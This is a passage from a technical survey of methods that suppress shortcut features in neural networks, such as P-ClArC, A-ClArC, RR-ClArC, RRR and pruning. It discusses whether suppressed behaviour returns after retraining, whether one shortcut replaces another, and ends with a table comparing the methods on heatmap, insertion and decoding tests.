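The insertion test shows a drop of 90% after pruning, even though the second unit still detects the artifact perfectly. A decoder would therefore do as well as before. To restore the behaviour, further training only has to increase one weight, which is much easier than learning to detect the artifact from scratch.

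Whether this happens depends on the training data. The derivative of the loss with respect to the second weight has the second unit's activation as a factor. If that unit responds only to the artifact and no training image contains it, the activation and the derivative are always zero, so the loss does not change the weight. If the images contain the artifact and it still predicts the label, a larger weight reduces the loss, so training increases the weight. This is a particular risk in the usual pruning cycle, where fine-tuning on the original images could rebuild the shortcut that pruning was meant to remove.

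Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) observed this kind of recovery in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They pruned neurons that represented a concept, retrained the models and tracked where the concept reappeared. Performance recovered quickly, and the concept moved partly to earlier layers and partly to remaining neurons that already represented similar meanings, like the second unit in the example.

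There is similar evidence from research on unlearning in language models. Che, Casper and colleagues reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo the effects of the leading unlearning methods. These methods mostly target knowledge rather than shortcuts, and few of them use relevance scores, so the result does not necessarily apply to ClArC or RRR.

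If the behaviour returns after further training, that also doesn't prove it was only hidden. Any network can learn a shortcut from data that reward it, even if it has never seen the artifact. A fair test would train a corrected network and one that had never learned the artifact on the same images, then compare how quickly each learns it. If the corrected network is much faster, the correction didn't remove everything it had learned about the artifact.

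The methods should also differ in how well their corrections last through further training. In P-ClArC, the projection can stay in place during that training, so the network cannot return to the direction it removes, although it can use others. RRR and RR-ClArC apply their penalties only during correction. Later fine-tuning without the penalty, on images in which the artifact still predicts the label, gives the network the same incentive that created the shortcut. A-ClArC has the same weakness once the altered images are no longer in the training data.

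### One shortcut can replace another

Even if the removed shortcut never returns, the network may rely more on another, such as the hurdles in the horse pictures. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. One of their benchmarks contains pictures of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. Methods for suppressing one shortcut often made networks rely more on the other.

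The second benchmark by Li and colleagues adds a watermark to ImageNet pictures to test a shortcut for the class "carton", similar to the one Anders and colleagues found with SpRAy. Li and colleagues report that the shortcut affects nearly every modern image model they examined. As a remedy, they propose training separate last layers for different shortcuts and combining them, but this requires knowing which shortcuts to expect.

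When a correction weakens a useful cue, the prediction error rises, and training strengthens any other cue that reduces it. The new cue may be the valid feature or a second artifact. In the coloured images that Ross and colleagues used, the only alternative was a valid rule, but this is rarely the case in real images.

Without retraining, P-ClArC cannot strengthen another shortcut in this way, because the weights after the projection stay fixed. The score may still depend on other artifacts the model already used, and these now make up a larger share of the remaining evidence. An insertion test for the removed artifact would not detect these artifacts or a shortcut strengthened by retraining. A test on images from a new source, such as another hospital, is more likely to reveal them.

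### When it is enough to stop the use

A hospital that uses a fixed network to classify skin lesions needs correct diagnoses whether or not there is a band-aid in the picture. If inserting many kinds of band-aids doesn't change the diagnosis, it makes little difference to patients whether a researcher could still detect the band-aid in an intermediate layer. The removed behaviour is also unlikely to return, because nobody retrains the network between patients. For this purpose, the insertion test and accuracy on lesions without band-aids are the measures that matter.

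Keeping the information can be useful. Reactive ClArC with the artifact condition must detect an artifact before suppressing it, and a feature that is an artifact for one class or task may be valid evidence for another. Complete erasure would prevent both uses. The result by He and colleagues shows that it would also remove the linear signal for any class correlated with the artifact.

Suppression is much less adequate when other people can modify the network. Someone who downloads the weights can delete P-ClArC's extra layer and restore the original behaviour without any training. Users of a shared encoder train new last layers on it, and these can pick up any artifact that the encoder still represents. A hospital network can also pick up the artifact again when it is regularly updated with new images from the same clinics. If the goal is to remove private or dangerous information, suppression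 fails even in a network that never changes, because the information is still encoded.

### Results by method

The table summarises the evidence for the first three tests. For a class or a behaviour, presenting an example of the class or a prompt that provokes the behaviour takes the place of inserting an artifact. A dash means the experiments described above did not include the test. None of these experiments was designed to test the fourth claim by retraining a corrected network on images in which the artifact still predicts the label.

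| Method | Heatmap | Insertion | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning one class | Failed on MNIST, where the digit's shape stayed visible | Passed, with 0% to 3% accuracy on the class | Likely to fail, since earlier layers are unchanged |
| Pruning by differential score | – | Partly passed, on the prompts used to choose the neurons | – |
| PCA-EGEM | – | Passed for the MNIST mark, nearly passed for film reviews, failed for grey frames | – |
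| P-ClArC | Mixed, with less relevance on band-aids but more on rounded corners | Mixed, and often at the cost of valid features | Passed for the CAV itself by construction, likely to fail in earlier layers |
| A-ClArC | Passed for three of four ImageNet artifacts | Passed for coloured digits, partly passed for the jigsaw pattern | Likely to fail in the frozen layers |
| RR-ClArC | – | Partly passed, usually with the best accuracy among the methods compared | Likely to fail in the frozen layers |
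| RRR | Passed with input gradients, only partly with Grad-CAM and LIME | Passed for small decoys, failed for brightness and colour | – |
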